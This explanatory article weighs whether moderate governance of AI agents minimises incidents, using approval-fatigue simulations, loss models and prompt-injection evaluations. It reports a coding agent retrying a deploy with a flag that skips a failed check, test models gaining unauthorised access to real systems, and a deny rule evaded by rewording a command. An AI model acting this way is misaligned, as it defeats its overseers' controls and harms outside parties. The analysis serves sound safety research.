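# Does moderate governance minimise incidents in AI systems?

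## What are governance intensity and incident rates, and how could they be related?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually restrict what the software may do. They write rules for it, require a person to approve certain actions, and run automated checks on others. Each such restriction or check is a control. Governance intensity is the overall level of control on a deployment, which depends on how many controls there are, how strict they are, and how much of the work they cover. The incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by some measure of use. Most organisations add controls because they assume that more governance means fewer incidents. A rival view is that moderate governance is safest, because very light and very heavy governance both produce more incidents.

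### One action under three controls

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and deploy software (put a new version into live use). Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skips the check.

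A team could have written "never skip the checks before a deploy" in the instructions file that the agent loads at the start of each session. The rule is then part of the text the model reads, but it only influences what the model tries to do. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes such instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". If the model overlooks the rule or treats this case as an exception, the command runs.

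Human approval works later, on the action itself. Before a command runs, the software pauses and shows a person an approval prompt with the command and a short description. The person can allow it, allow it and all similar commands from then on, or refuse it. The command waits for an answer whatever the model was trying to do, so the control's effectiveness depends entirely on how well the person decides.

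Automated checks come in two forms. One compares the text of a command with a fixed pattern and blocks the command if it matches. Anthropic calls these patterns permission rules, but they count as checks rather than written rules because the surrounding software enforces them and the model cannot overlook them. The other form uses a classifier, a second model that assesses from the user's messages and the proposed command whether the user authorised it. According to Anthropic, the classifier by default blocks deploys to production, the live system that customers use. The agent receives the reason for a block and may try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

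### Why intensity is not one number

Teams with the same control density (the number of controls per task or per action) can have quite different problems. Suppose three teams each add ten controls. The first adds ten rules, and one model has to follow them all at once. The second adds ten approvals, which all take the same reviewer's time and can lead to approval fatigue, the decline in attention as prompts accumulate. The third adds ten automated checks, which aren't subject to fatigue, but their mistakes add up. If each check wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the ten together stop nearly 10%.

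Counting rules also doesn't measure how strict they are. In Claude Code, one deny rule can block every command for Amazon's cloud, and even a narrower allow rule can't make an exception. Ten deny rules that each match one way of writing a command may restrict the agent far less. For example, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match the same push written as `git -C . push`.

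The kind of control can change even when the number of controls does not. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a policy, used alongside the sandbox, on when the agent must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person and leaves the sandbox, the policy and the limits unchanged. Counting controls would show no change in governance intensity, yet the share of dangerous actions that get through could be very different.

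Having a control in place doesn't mean it works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human approval is not a meaningful control if the person sees the wrong evidence, or sees it after the consequential change. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole organisations, between governance formalisation (visible structures such as committees, policies and designated roles) and governance control (the actual ability to exercise authority over what the system does). A firm could therefore double its formalisation without gaining any control.

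*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) still compresses all this into one number, an automation level *A* between 0 and 1 that is roughly the reverse of governance intensity. It scores who decides (0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves, 1 if the system decides), how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly failures come to light. The paper takes the largest of the three scores as *A*, on the reasoning that one weak point is enough to let harm through. It mentions the average as an alternative, and no data has yet settled which to use. The choice can change which deployment ranks as more automated. For example, a deployment that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 is more automated than one that scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 if *A* is the maximum (0.9 against 0.6), but less automated if *A* is the average (0.53 against 0.57).

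*Minimal Oversight* (2026) is more cautious and gives each class of task its own governance intensity, based on the fraction of that class which the AI system may handle in a given period. Governance intensity for a whole deployment is best read as a rough ordering. It can be used to distinguish an agent with almost no controls from one that needs approval for every command, but not to reliably rank two deployments in the middle that use different kinds of control.

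### Incidents, errors and the choice of denominator

An incident is an event in which an AI system's action caused harm, though some sources also count events that could have caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the definitions diverge. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" events. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards".

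Counting near misses as incidents can hide the effect of governance. When a check blocks the deploy with the skipped verification, what might have been an incident becomes a near miss. A count that includes near misses will show no improvement from that control, and may even show a deterioration if the organisation learned of the attempt only because the check stopped it. Counts also depend on where one incident ends and the next begins. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that a single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover several instances of harm.

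The error rate is the share of outputs or actions that are wrong, whether or not harm follows. Srivastava and Sah's formula for the expected loss from one decision shows how errors and incidents are connected:

$$E[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

Here *F* is a failure, *H* is harm, *S* is the severity of the harm and *A* is the automation level. The first factor is in effect an error rate. Multiplying it by the second factor, the chance that a failure leads to harm, gives an incident rate. For example, if an agent gets 2% of its deploys wrong and one in ten of those harms customers, the incident rate is 2 per 1,000 deploys. An approval step that stops half of the wrong deploys, harmful or not, lowers the incident rate to 1 per 1,000 but leaves the agent's error rate at 2%. A study that measured only the agent's errors would therefore show no benefit from the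 approval step.

An incident rate also needs a denominator, which controls can change. In a hypothetical example, two teams give their agents the same 1,000 tasks. The agent under heavy control works in smaller steps and shorter sessions because approvals and checks keep interrupting it.

| | Light control | Heavy control |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Sessions | 200 | 500 |
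| Incidents | 10 | 15 |
| Incidents per 1,000 actions | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Incidents per 100 sessions | 5 | 3 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 15 |

Under heavy control, the incident rate is 40% lower per action and per session, but 50% higher per task. The task is the better unit here because the teams wanted the same work done, and heavy control only split it into more actions and sessions. But the per-task rate can also be misleading, for instance if a heavily controlled team keeps its hardest work away from the agent.

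Published figures need the same care. In a sample of its employees' work, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. The second figure sounds far worse. Yet if a session contained 25 checked actions, a 0.4% chance of a block on each would produce at least one block in nearly 10% of sessions. (The two figures come from different users, and Gusto's include blocks that were correct, so the arithmetic shows only how much the unit matters.)

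### Catches, misses and false alarms

A control that reviews actions can make two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error. In another invented example, 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous.

| | Dangerous action (20) | Harmless action (980) |
|---|---|---|
| The control stops it | Catch: 16 | False alarm: 49 |
| The control lets it run | Miss: 4 | Correct pass: 931 |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer or check stops, out of those it is shown. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The control also stops 49 of the 980 harmless actions, or 5%. Because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones, even this modest rate means that about three in four of the user's 65 interruptions are false alarms.

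The catch rate covers only the actions that reach the control. If a reviewer sees half of the dangerous actions an agent attempts and stops 90% of those, the reviewer stops 45% of all the dangerous actions attempted.

Safeguards that catch more dangerous actions usually block more harmless ones too. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a fast filter tuned to block when in doubt and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower review reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, though the sample had only 52 dangerous actions.

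A miss can become an incident directly. A false alarm takes up time, but it normally raises the incident rate only when people respond by reviewing less carefully or by bypassing a control, which means switching it off, widening it or avoiding it to get work done.

### Four possible shapes

The invented figures below show how the number of incidents per 10,000 tasks might change as an organisation moves from very light control (level 1) to very heavy control (level 5). The last two columns compare two firms that add the same number of controls but choose different ones.

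| Level of control | Steady fall | Fall to a plateau | U shape | No stable shape: firm P | No stable shape: firm Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 52 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 22 | 11 | 47 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 38 | 14 | 15 |

The steady fall and the plateau are both monotone relations, meaning that each added control lowers the incident rate or leaves it unchanged. But they have different implications for whether an organisation should go beyond level 3. An organisation that stops there would have three times as many incidents as at level 5 under a steady fall, but almost the same number under a plateau.

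The U shape is the only one of these on which moderate governance is reliably safer than heavy governance. It appears as an inverted U in papers that plot safety instead of incidents. Diminishing returns alone would not produce a U, because extra controls that had no effect would only flatten the curve. For the curve to turn upwards, the next control has to cause more incidents than it prevents, for example by weakening a control that was working. Anyone who argues for the U shape needs to explain how that happens.

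In the last two columns, the amount of control predicts very little. Firm P starts by removing the agent's access to the production database, which immediately prevents most of its incidents. Firm Q starts with pages of written rules and removes the access only at level 5. Pooling enough firms like these would produce a scatter plot with no curve. Johnson and Naimi (2026) report something similar in *When Agent Governance Helps*, which studies AI agents doing healthcare administration. On models with limited capacity, a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters gave no reliable benefit, while one sentence telling the agent to verify what it had written raised the number of fully successful runs from 2 in 20 to 4 in 20. They measured task success, not incidents, and two extra successes could easily be luck, but the example illustrates how the form of a control could matter more than the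 quantity.

### Three curves that look alike

Much of the dispute about heavy governance conflates three quantities: the incidents that happen, the incidents that someone records, and the combined cost of incidents and controls. The next table reuses the plateau from the previous table and adds more invented figures. Each incident costs $1,000, and costs are in thousands of dollars per 10,000 tasks.

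| Level of control | Actual incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents | Cost of incidents | Cost of controls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | 15 | 60% | 9 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 80% | 12 | 15 | 50 | 65 |

Actual incidents never rise as governance intensifies. Recorded incidents follow a clear U shape because heavy governance adds monitoring and reporting duties that reveal more of the incidents that occur. Total cost also follows a U shape, but because controls are expensive. An analyst who saw only the recorded figures would wrongly conclude that level 3 has the fewest incidents, and one who saw only the costs might make the same mistake.

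A U-shaped curve for recorded incidents does not imply one for actual incidents, or vice versa. If staff stop reporting incidents once every report triggers an inquiry, actual incidents can rise under heavy governance while recorded incidents fall. This difference matters in practice because records depend partly on people reporting what they see. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the known incidents.

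The cheapest level of governance depends on how much an incident costs. If the cost of an incident in the table rises from $1,000 to $100,000, the cheapest level shifts from 3 to 4, even though the number of incidents at each level stays the same. Srivastava and Sah derive this result more generally. In their model, the total cost is the sum of the direct cost of automation, the cost of human oversight and the expected loss, and the level of automation that minimises it falls as harms become more severe. More oversight always means less harm, but the cheapest policy can still lie between full automation and full human control. They also assume that the automation level has no effect on how often the system fails, which excludes the possibility that extra controls make the agent's own work worse. Their argument supports moderation on grounds of cost, but gives no reason to expect that heavy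 governance would produce more incidents.

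## Why should more control mean fewer incidents, and what happens with very little?

The argument for a steady fall in incidents as control increases is that an approval or an automated check can stop an action but can't start one. If nothing else changes, adding such a control can only prevent incidents. How many it prevents depends on what the existing controls miss.

### What each extra layer removes

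Suppose an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions in every 1,000 tasks, and each one that runs causes an incident. A check that misses 30% of them lets 6 through. If a second check also misses 30%, independently of the first, it lets through 1.8 of those 6. The table continues the calculation.

| Independent layers | Dangerous actions let through | Incidents per 1,000 tasks | Prevented by the latest layer |
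|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | |
| 1 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Each layer stops 70% of what reaches it, but less reaches each successive layer. The first layer prevents 14 incidents and the fourth prevents about 0.4, so an organisation that counted its incidents would probably see a plateau even though incidents kept falling. The small numbers at the bottom of the table also matter for the U shape because a rare side effect can outweigh them. If the fourth layer caused one extra incident in every 2,000 tasks, the organisation would have fewer incidents without that layer, but the same side effect at the first layer would be too small to notice.

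Independence is a generous assumption, since layers often share weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact result for two layers that judge the same input. If the layers have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\,s_1 s_2$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two layers' misses. A layer with miss rate $m$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m - m^2}$, or about 0.46 when it misses 30%. When $r$ is zero, the share let through is just the product of the miss rates. For two layers that each miss 30%, a correlation of 0.5 raises that share from 9% to 19.5%. At a correlation of 1 the share is 30%, and the second layer adds nothing. So correlation can shrink the gain from a second layer, but it can't make the layer harmful. As Alotaibi and Ahmed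 point out, the second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first one admits.

Shared failures alone therefore can't produce a U shape. An added layer can raise the incident rate only by changing something outside itself. The other controls might catch less, for example because reviewers relax when they know another check follows theirs. Or the agent might attempt dangerous actions more often, perhaps while looking for a way around a block.

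This calculation doesn't apply to written rules, because they only influence what the model attempts. An eleventh rule could weaken the effect of the first ten, so the case for a steady fall in incidents is weaker for rules.

### Where the loss model gets its answer

A more formal version of the case uses Srivastava and Sah's formula, which multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. This product equals the expected loss if there is no loss without harm and no harm without a failure. Under the first assumption, the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. Under the second, the probability of harm is the product of the first two factors.

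If every failed output that takes effect causes harm, the middle factor, the probability of harm given a failure, equals the probability that a failed output takes effect. An organisation can measure this by recording how often a reviewer, a check or an emergency stop blocks a failed output in time.

In their worked example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month, and 3% of the decisions fail. Under high automation, 85% of failures lead to harm, which gives 25.5 incidents a month (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85). Under low automation, 15% do, which gives 4.5. At $50,000 per incident, the expected loss falls from $1,275,000 a month to $225,000. Even if the extra review costs $100,000, that is far less than the $1,050,000 reduction in expected loss.

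The 85% and the 15% are assumed, so the example is not strong support for heavier control. The 15% is also optimistic even within the example. Human reviewers see only approvals above $10,000, yet the calculation assumes they catch 85% of all failures, which requires nearly every failure to occur in a large loan. If they caught 20% instead, the lender would still have 24 incidents a month.

The same dependence on assumptions appears in the general model. Differentiating the expected loss with respect to the automation level *A* gives

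$$\frac{\partial E[\text{Loss}]}{\partial A} = P(F) \times \frac{\partial P(H \mid F, A)}{\partial A} \times E[S \mid H]$$

The first and last factors are positive, so the whole expression has the same sign as the middle one. Srivastava and Sah assume that the middle factor is positive, meaning that automation raises the chance that a failure does harm and oversight lowers it. If overloaded reviewers let more failures through, the middle factor could instead be negative at low levels of automation, and the same formula would produce a U-shaped curve. The decomposition helps organise the dispute but can't settle it, because the formula allows either assumption.

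Their historical case has the same limitation. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes when a faulty software update reactivated old code, which traded automatically until people halted it. Srivastava and Sah estimate that automatic halts and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, but this estimate depends on an assumed 15% chance that a failure would still have caused harm. The case shows how expensive very light control can be when software acts faster than people can respond, but not how much of the loss a given amount of oversight would have prevented.

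The paper leaves empirical validation to future work, for which it calls for data on more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from deployments with low automation. It also calls for the number of deployments that the incidents came from, because researchers can't calculate incident rates without it.

In the model, a control prevents fewer incidents when the system it guards is more reliable, because the formula multiplies its factors. This holds whether or not the disputed assumption is true. If the lender's AI failed in 0.3% of decisions instead of 3%, the same review would prevent 2.1 incidents a month, down from 21.

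### The cheapest level and the safest level

The level of automation that Srivastava and Sah call optimal minimises total cost rather than the number of incidents. At that level, automating slightly less would add as much expense as it would save in expected losses. More oversight would still prevent incidents, but it would cost more than the incidents would have.

Invented figures for 1,000 tasks make the difference visible. Each incident costs $1,000.

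| Level of control | Incidents | Cost of incidents | Cost of controls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 2 | 2 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 3 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | 0.9 | $900 | $2,000 | $2,900 |

Total cost is lowest at level 3, but incidents are lowest at level 4. Moving from level 3 to level 4 costs $1,000 and prevents a tenth of an incident, so it is worth the money only if an incident costs more than $10,000.

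The cheapest level of control also depends on whose costs are counted. In the lending example, the $50,000 consists of fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation. An applicant whom the system wrongly refuses may lose far more than the lender does. Suppose each incident in the table costs the organisation $1,000 and its customers another $14,000. Level 3 is still cheapest for the organisation, but level 4 is cheaper for everyone taken together ($15,500 against $16,000). So choosing moderate control to minimise the organisation's own costs may result in too little control when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

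### The same models with and without a check

A better test of light governance is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a control. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, did this in July 2026 in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, 10 times each. In these scenarios, material that an agent reads contains instructions planted to make it act against its user. An attack succeeded if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test.

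| Model | Successful attacks without the check | Successful attacks with the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models (Anthropic) | 0.09% on average | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell by 69%, to about 31% of the original rate. This happens to be close to the 30% miss rate in the calculation above.

The reviewing agent may not have caused all of this fall. The test compared two Codex settings, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In Full Access mode, the setting without the check, the local environment enforces no rules. Auto-review mode has the sandbox as well as the reviewing agent, so the test can't separate their effects. This matters little for whether some control is better than none, but it matters when choosing which control to use.

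OpenAI's own results for the reviewer look much better. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack. These tests used different attacks and a different measure, which counts how often the reviewer catches actions that reach it and so excludes attacks that succeed without leaving the sandbox. The OpenAI team also warns that the reviewer does not guarantee security, because human and automated testers had found ways to mislead it.

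The Claude comparison shows very little about the check. Without it, only about one attack in 1,100 (0.09%) succeeded, so there was almost nothing to prevent. With it, none of 720 attempts succeeded, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% even if the attempts were independent, and ten runs of the same scenario probably were not independent. The result does fit the multiplication in Srivastava and Sah's formula, in which a control adds little to a system that already rarely fails.

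Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, which it published when it announced that its own check would become the default in Claude Code. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model. Both products used Trajectory Labs' browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test. These are good reasons to distrust a ranking of the two companies' products, but they are weaker objections to the comparison within one model, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same scenarios in both settings.

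Every run contained an attack, so the percentages are not incident rates for ordinary work either. If one task in 1,000 exposed an agent to attacks like these, GPT-5.6 Sol would have 0.19 incidents per 1,000 tasks without the check and 0.06 with it. The check would prevent the same proportion of incidents, but an organisation would need many thousands of tasks to notice the benefit in its own records.

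Claude models without the check also had a much lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol with it. A firm with hardly any controls could therefore have fewer incidents than a heavily controlled one because it chose a different model. Anyone who compared the firms without accounting for the model would wrongly attribute the difference to light governance.

Adding controls doesn't help all models equally or reliably, so guardrails that help one model may not help another. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated control room under attack. When all ten optional guardrails were added, the share of sessions that lost a critical safety function fell from 27.1% to 20.2% with one model and rose from 36.4% to 38.5% with another. The rise is small enough to be chance, given about 290 sessions per condition and a single random seed. The baseline also kept some fixed rules and an approval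 step, so these results don't show what happens with no controls at all.

### How firm the light end is

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when a basic barrier was missing from its tests. A misconfiguration left supposedly isolated machines connected to the internet, and in 6 of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its released versions, and the company believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

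According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the instructions couldn't block a connection. Working isolation would have kept the models away from real systems whatever the instructions were. The cause is therefore unusually clear, although we can't tell from a single case how much each missing control contributed. The claim that safeguards were absent is also Anthropic's own judgement, and the company has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

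The case also shows why records can make light control look safer than it is. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it reviewed its logs in July. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), which relies on the company's account, reports that two of the organisations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them. Without that review, these tests might have had no recorded incidents.

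It is therefore fairly certain that, where governance is light, adding controls that physically prevent or stop actions reduces incidents. Such a control can't add incidents unless something else changes, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a large reduction under attack. The size of the benefit is much less certain. It ranged from 69% to undetectable within a single evaluation, and none of these tests measured incidents in ordinary work. Surveys of security breaches can't fill this gap because they compare different firms rather than the same system with and without a control.

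The evidence is also mostly about the first step from no control to some. Trajectory Labs compared an almost unguarded agent with one under a single package of safeguards, and the containment failure involved the loss of a barrier that almost everyone would consider basic. Incidents would drop at first whether they then kept falling, levelled off or rose again as control increased, so results like these can't distinguish between the three patterns.

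## How can more human approvals let more dangerous actions through?

Adding an approval step can let more dangerous actions through only if it changes something else, such as how carefully the reviewer decides. After a hundred requests, a reviewer may develop approval fatigue and approve a dangerous action that they would have refused at the start of the day.

### When an extra request helps

The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that go to a person for approval. Let $s$ be the share of the dangerous actions that reach the reviewer, and $c$ the catch rate. Then

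$$\text{share of dangerous actions caught} = s \times c$$

Raising the escalation rate $e$ raises $s$ but may lower $c$. The product grows only while

$$\frac{1}{s}\frac{ds}{de} > -\frac{1}{c}\frac{dc}{de}$$

The share sent to the reviewer has to grow proportionally faster than the catch rate falls. The example below uses invented figures for an agent that attempts 100 dangerous actions among many harmless ones.

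| Escalation rate | Dangerous actions sent | Catch rate needed to match the row above | Actual catch rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | | 90% | 54 |
| 30% | 80 | 67.5% | 75% | 60 |
| 100% | 100 | 60% | 40% | 40 |

The reviewer catches more dangerous actions after the move from 10% to 30%, because they see a third more of them and the catch rate falls by only a sixth. The move to 100% reduces the number caught, because the reviewer sees just a quarter more dangerous actions while the catch rate drops by almost half.

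This kind of reversal is more likely when the check is good at identifying dangerous actions. Suppose the check sends 80 of the 100 dangerous actions for approval at a 30% escalation rate. Escalating everything would send only 20 more, so it would let more dangerous actions through if the catch rate fell by more than 20%. If the check picked actions at random, a 30% escalation rate would send only 30 dangerous actions, and the catch rate would have to fall by more than 70% before full escalation did worse. An organisation whose check can hardly tell dangerous actions from harmless ones therefore has more reason to require approval for every action.

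### A reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer whose catch rate falls in this way. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package, deploying to a test server or running a disguised command that deletes files. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous.

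An automated check gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and all others go to the reviewer, so lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate.

The reviewer's catch rate, which Turan calls reliability, is

$$r = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \text{load} - C)\big)$$

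The load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far. $C$ is reviewer capacity, the number they can handle before their catch rate starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one is 80% at the 35th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan varied the threshold for three capacities and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the check let them run or because the reviewer approved them.

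| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best setting sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer and lets about 35 dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 lets about 47 through. A larger capacity lets fewer through and raises the best escalation rate, but the curve is still U-shaped because even a capacity of 50 is well below 125. If capacity were 125 or more, the reviewer would never tire and full escalation would let no dangerous actions through.

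Turan makes claims only about the shape of the curve, not its level, because the set is mostly hard cases that the check scores badly. The simulation also counts every dangerous action equally, so it can't show whether the ones that get through are the severe ones.

### The same paper's case for escalating almost everything

Turan also calculated which threshold is cheapest, and the answer was to escalate nearly every action. The calculation assigns these costs:

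| Label | Runs without review | Goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Escalating all 125 actions costs 73 in total, 42 for the safe actions and 31 for those that should be blocked. A threshold that let all 42 safe actions run, but also let through one that should have been blocked, would save 42 and add 49, so it would cost more than escalating everything. The actual check was far less accurate than that. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send almost all of the safe ones to the reviewer too.

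The two results conflict only because they assume different reviewers. The cost table assumes a reviewer who is always right, so an action that should be blocked costs 1 once it reaches the reviewer, however many requests came before it. A tired reviewer might approve that action, and then it should cost 50. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer misses 57% of dangerous actions when everything is escalated. If those misses fell evenly on the two dangerous groups, escalating everything would cost about 1,090 instead of 73.

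The result for weighted errors also depends on Turan's choice to count a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio Turan kept fixed. A smaller ratio would favour letting more actions run. A better check would too, though the effect was slight in Turan's test. The threshold with the lowest weighted error rose only from 0 to 10 when a stronger language model did the scoring.

So an organisation that tunes its check as if the reviewer were perfect will tend to choose a very high escalation rate, at which a reviewer who gets tired does worst.

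### Harmless requests have to come first

Turan's U shape depends on the order of the requests as well as on fatigue. In the model, the chance of catching a dangerous action depends only on how many requests the reviewer has already handled, so requests that come after the action can't affect it.

Suppose the reviewer took requests in order of risk score, highest first. Lowering the threshold would add only lower-scoring requests, which would join the back of the queue. The reviewer would catch the earlier dangerous actions as often as before. Any dangerous action among the new requests would have at least a 20% chance of being caught, whereas before it would have run without review. The threshold could therefore keep dropping until every action was escalated without letting more danger through. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate, although accurate scores would reduce the total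 danger let through.

The next table shows how much the order matters when the reviewer sees all 125 actions. The last two columns give the results of Turan's formula for other orders.

| Reviewer capacity | Turan's best threshold | Full escalation, Turan's result | Full escalation, random order | Full escalation, all dangerous actions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 69% | 61% | 52% |
| 25 | 42% | 57% | 52% | 37% |
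| 50 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 14% |

If the dangerous actions came first in the queue, escalating everything would let less danger through than Turan's best threshold at every capacity. Turan's figures for full escalation are worse than a random order would give, which suggests that dangerous actions came rather late in the simulated queue. The last column shows a limit that no real check would reach, because it requires scores that perfectly separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

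In this model, sending one more dangerous action to the reviewer never lowers the expected number caught, wherever it falls in the queue. It moves every later request back one place, which cuts each one's chance of being caught by at most two percentage points. Even if all the later requests were dangerous, the expected total caught would be the same as if the new one had joined at the back, where it would still have a 20% chance of being caught. The whole upturn therefore comes from harmless requests that use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive.

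Reviewers can sort requests by risk where requests pile up, for example in a queue that one reviewer handles for many agents. This is much harder for someone supervising a single coding agent, which proposes one command at a time and waits for an answer, so a dangerous command can't be reviewed before the harmless ones that came earlier. The remaining option is to ask about fewer harmless actions. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also assumes fatigue, is consistent with this. The ranking of approval policies changes with the fatigue settings, and fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

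### How far the catch rate has to fall

Two thirds of the actions in Turan's set are dangerous, which is unusual. In ordinary work nearly all actions are harmless, so a tiring reviewer has many more chances to lose attention. The example in the opening section had 20 dangerous actions in 1,000 and a check that stopped 65 actions, 16 of them dangerous. Suppose the check sends those 65 to a person with a capacity of 25, and dangerous requests are spread evenly through the queue. The table compares this with sending all 1,000, under different assumptions about how low the catch rate can fall.

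| Lowest catch rate | Caught when the reviewer sees 65 actions | Caught when the reviewer sees all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Turan's assumption) | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| 70% | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| 100% (no fatigue) | 16.0 | 20.0 |

Asking for approval of every action loses more than half of the catches with Turan's floor of 20%, but is slightly better with a floor of 70%. Fatigue is present in both cases, so it doesn't establish a U shape by itself. Tired reviewers' accuracy also has to fall far enough to outweigh the benefit of seeing more dangerous actions.

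Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the U shape follows from it, and calls for a study that fits the curve to real people. The direction of the assumption is reasonable. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for example, found that people reviewing code from AI agents left 28% fewer comments as their approval rates rose. But there is no such evidence for the slope of 2 percentage points per request or the floor of 20%.

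The simulated reviewer also never recovers. If a break restored full attention, a person could handle 1,000 requests in 40 batches of 25 and miss nothing. The reviewer's accuracy depends on the number of requests between breaks, which could differ greatly between two organisations with the same escalation rate. By contrast, Turan's curve underestimates mistakes at the start of a session, since a real reviewer makes some even when fresh.

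Another problem is that the labels are one author's judgements, and there may be no single correct set. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who followed compliance rules strictly. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The majority label matched Turan's for 74% of the actions. These reviewers were simulated, so real ones might agree more or less.

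This disagreement affects how strong the U is more than whether it exists. By Turan's labels, dangerous actions are about twice as common as harmless ones. By the pragmatic reviewer's labels, harmless actions are more than twice as common as dangerous ones, so a larger share of the reviewer's attention would go to requests that didn't need it.

The dangerous group of 83 actions may also be too broad. It includes 52 labelled as needing human approval, and an attentive reviewer might rightly allow many of these. The simulation counts a tired reviewer's approval of any of them as danger let through. A stricter measure would count only the 31 actions that should be blocked, and could give a different best escalation rate.

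### FALCON

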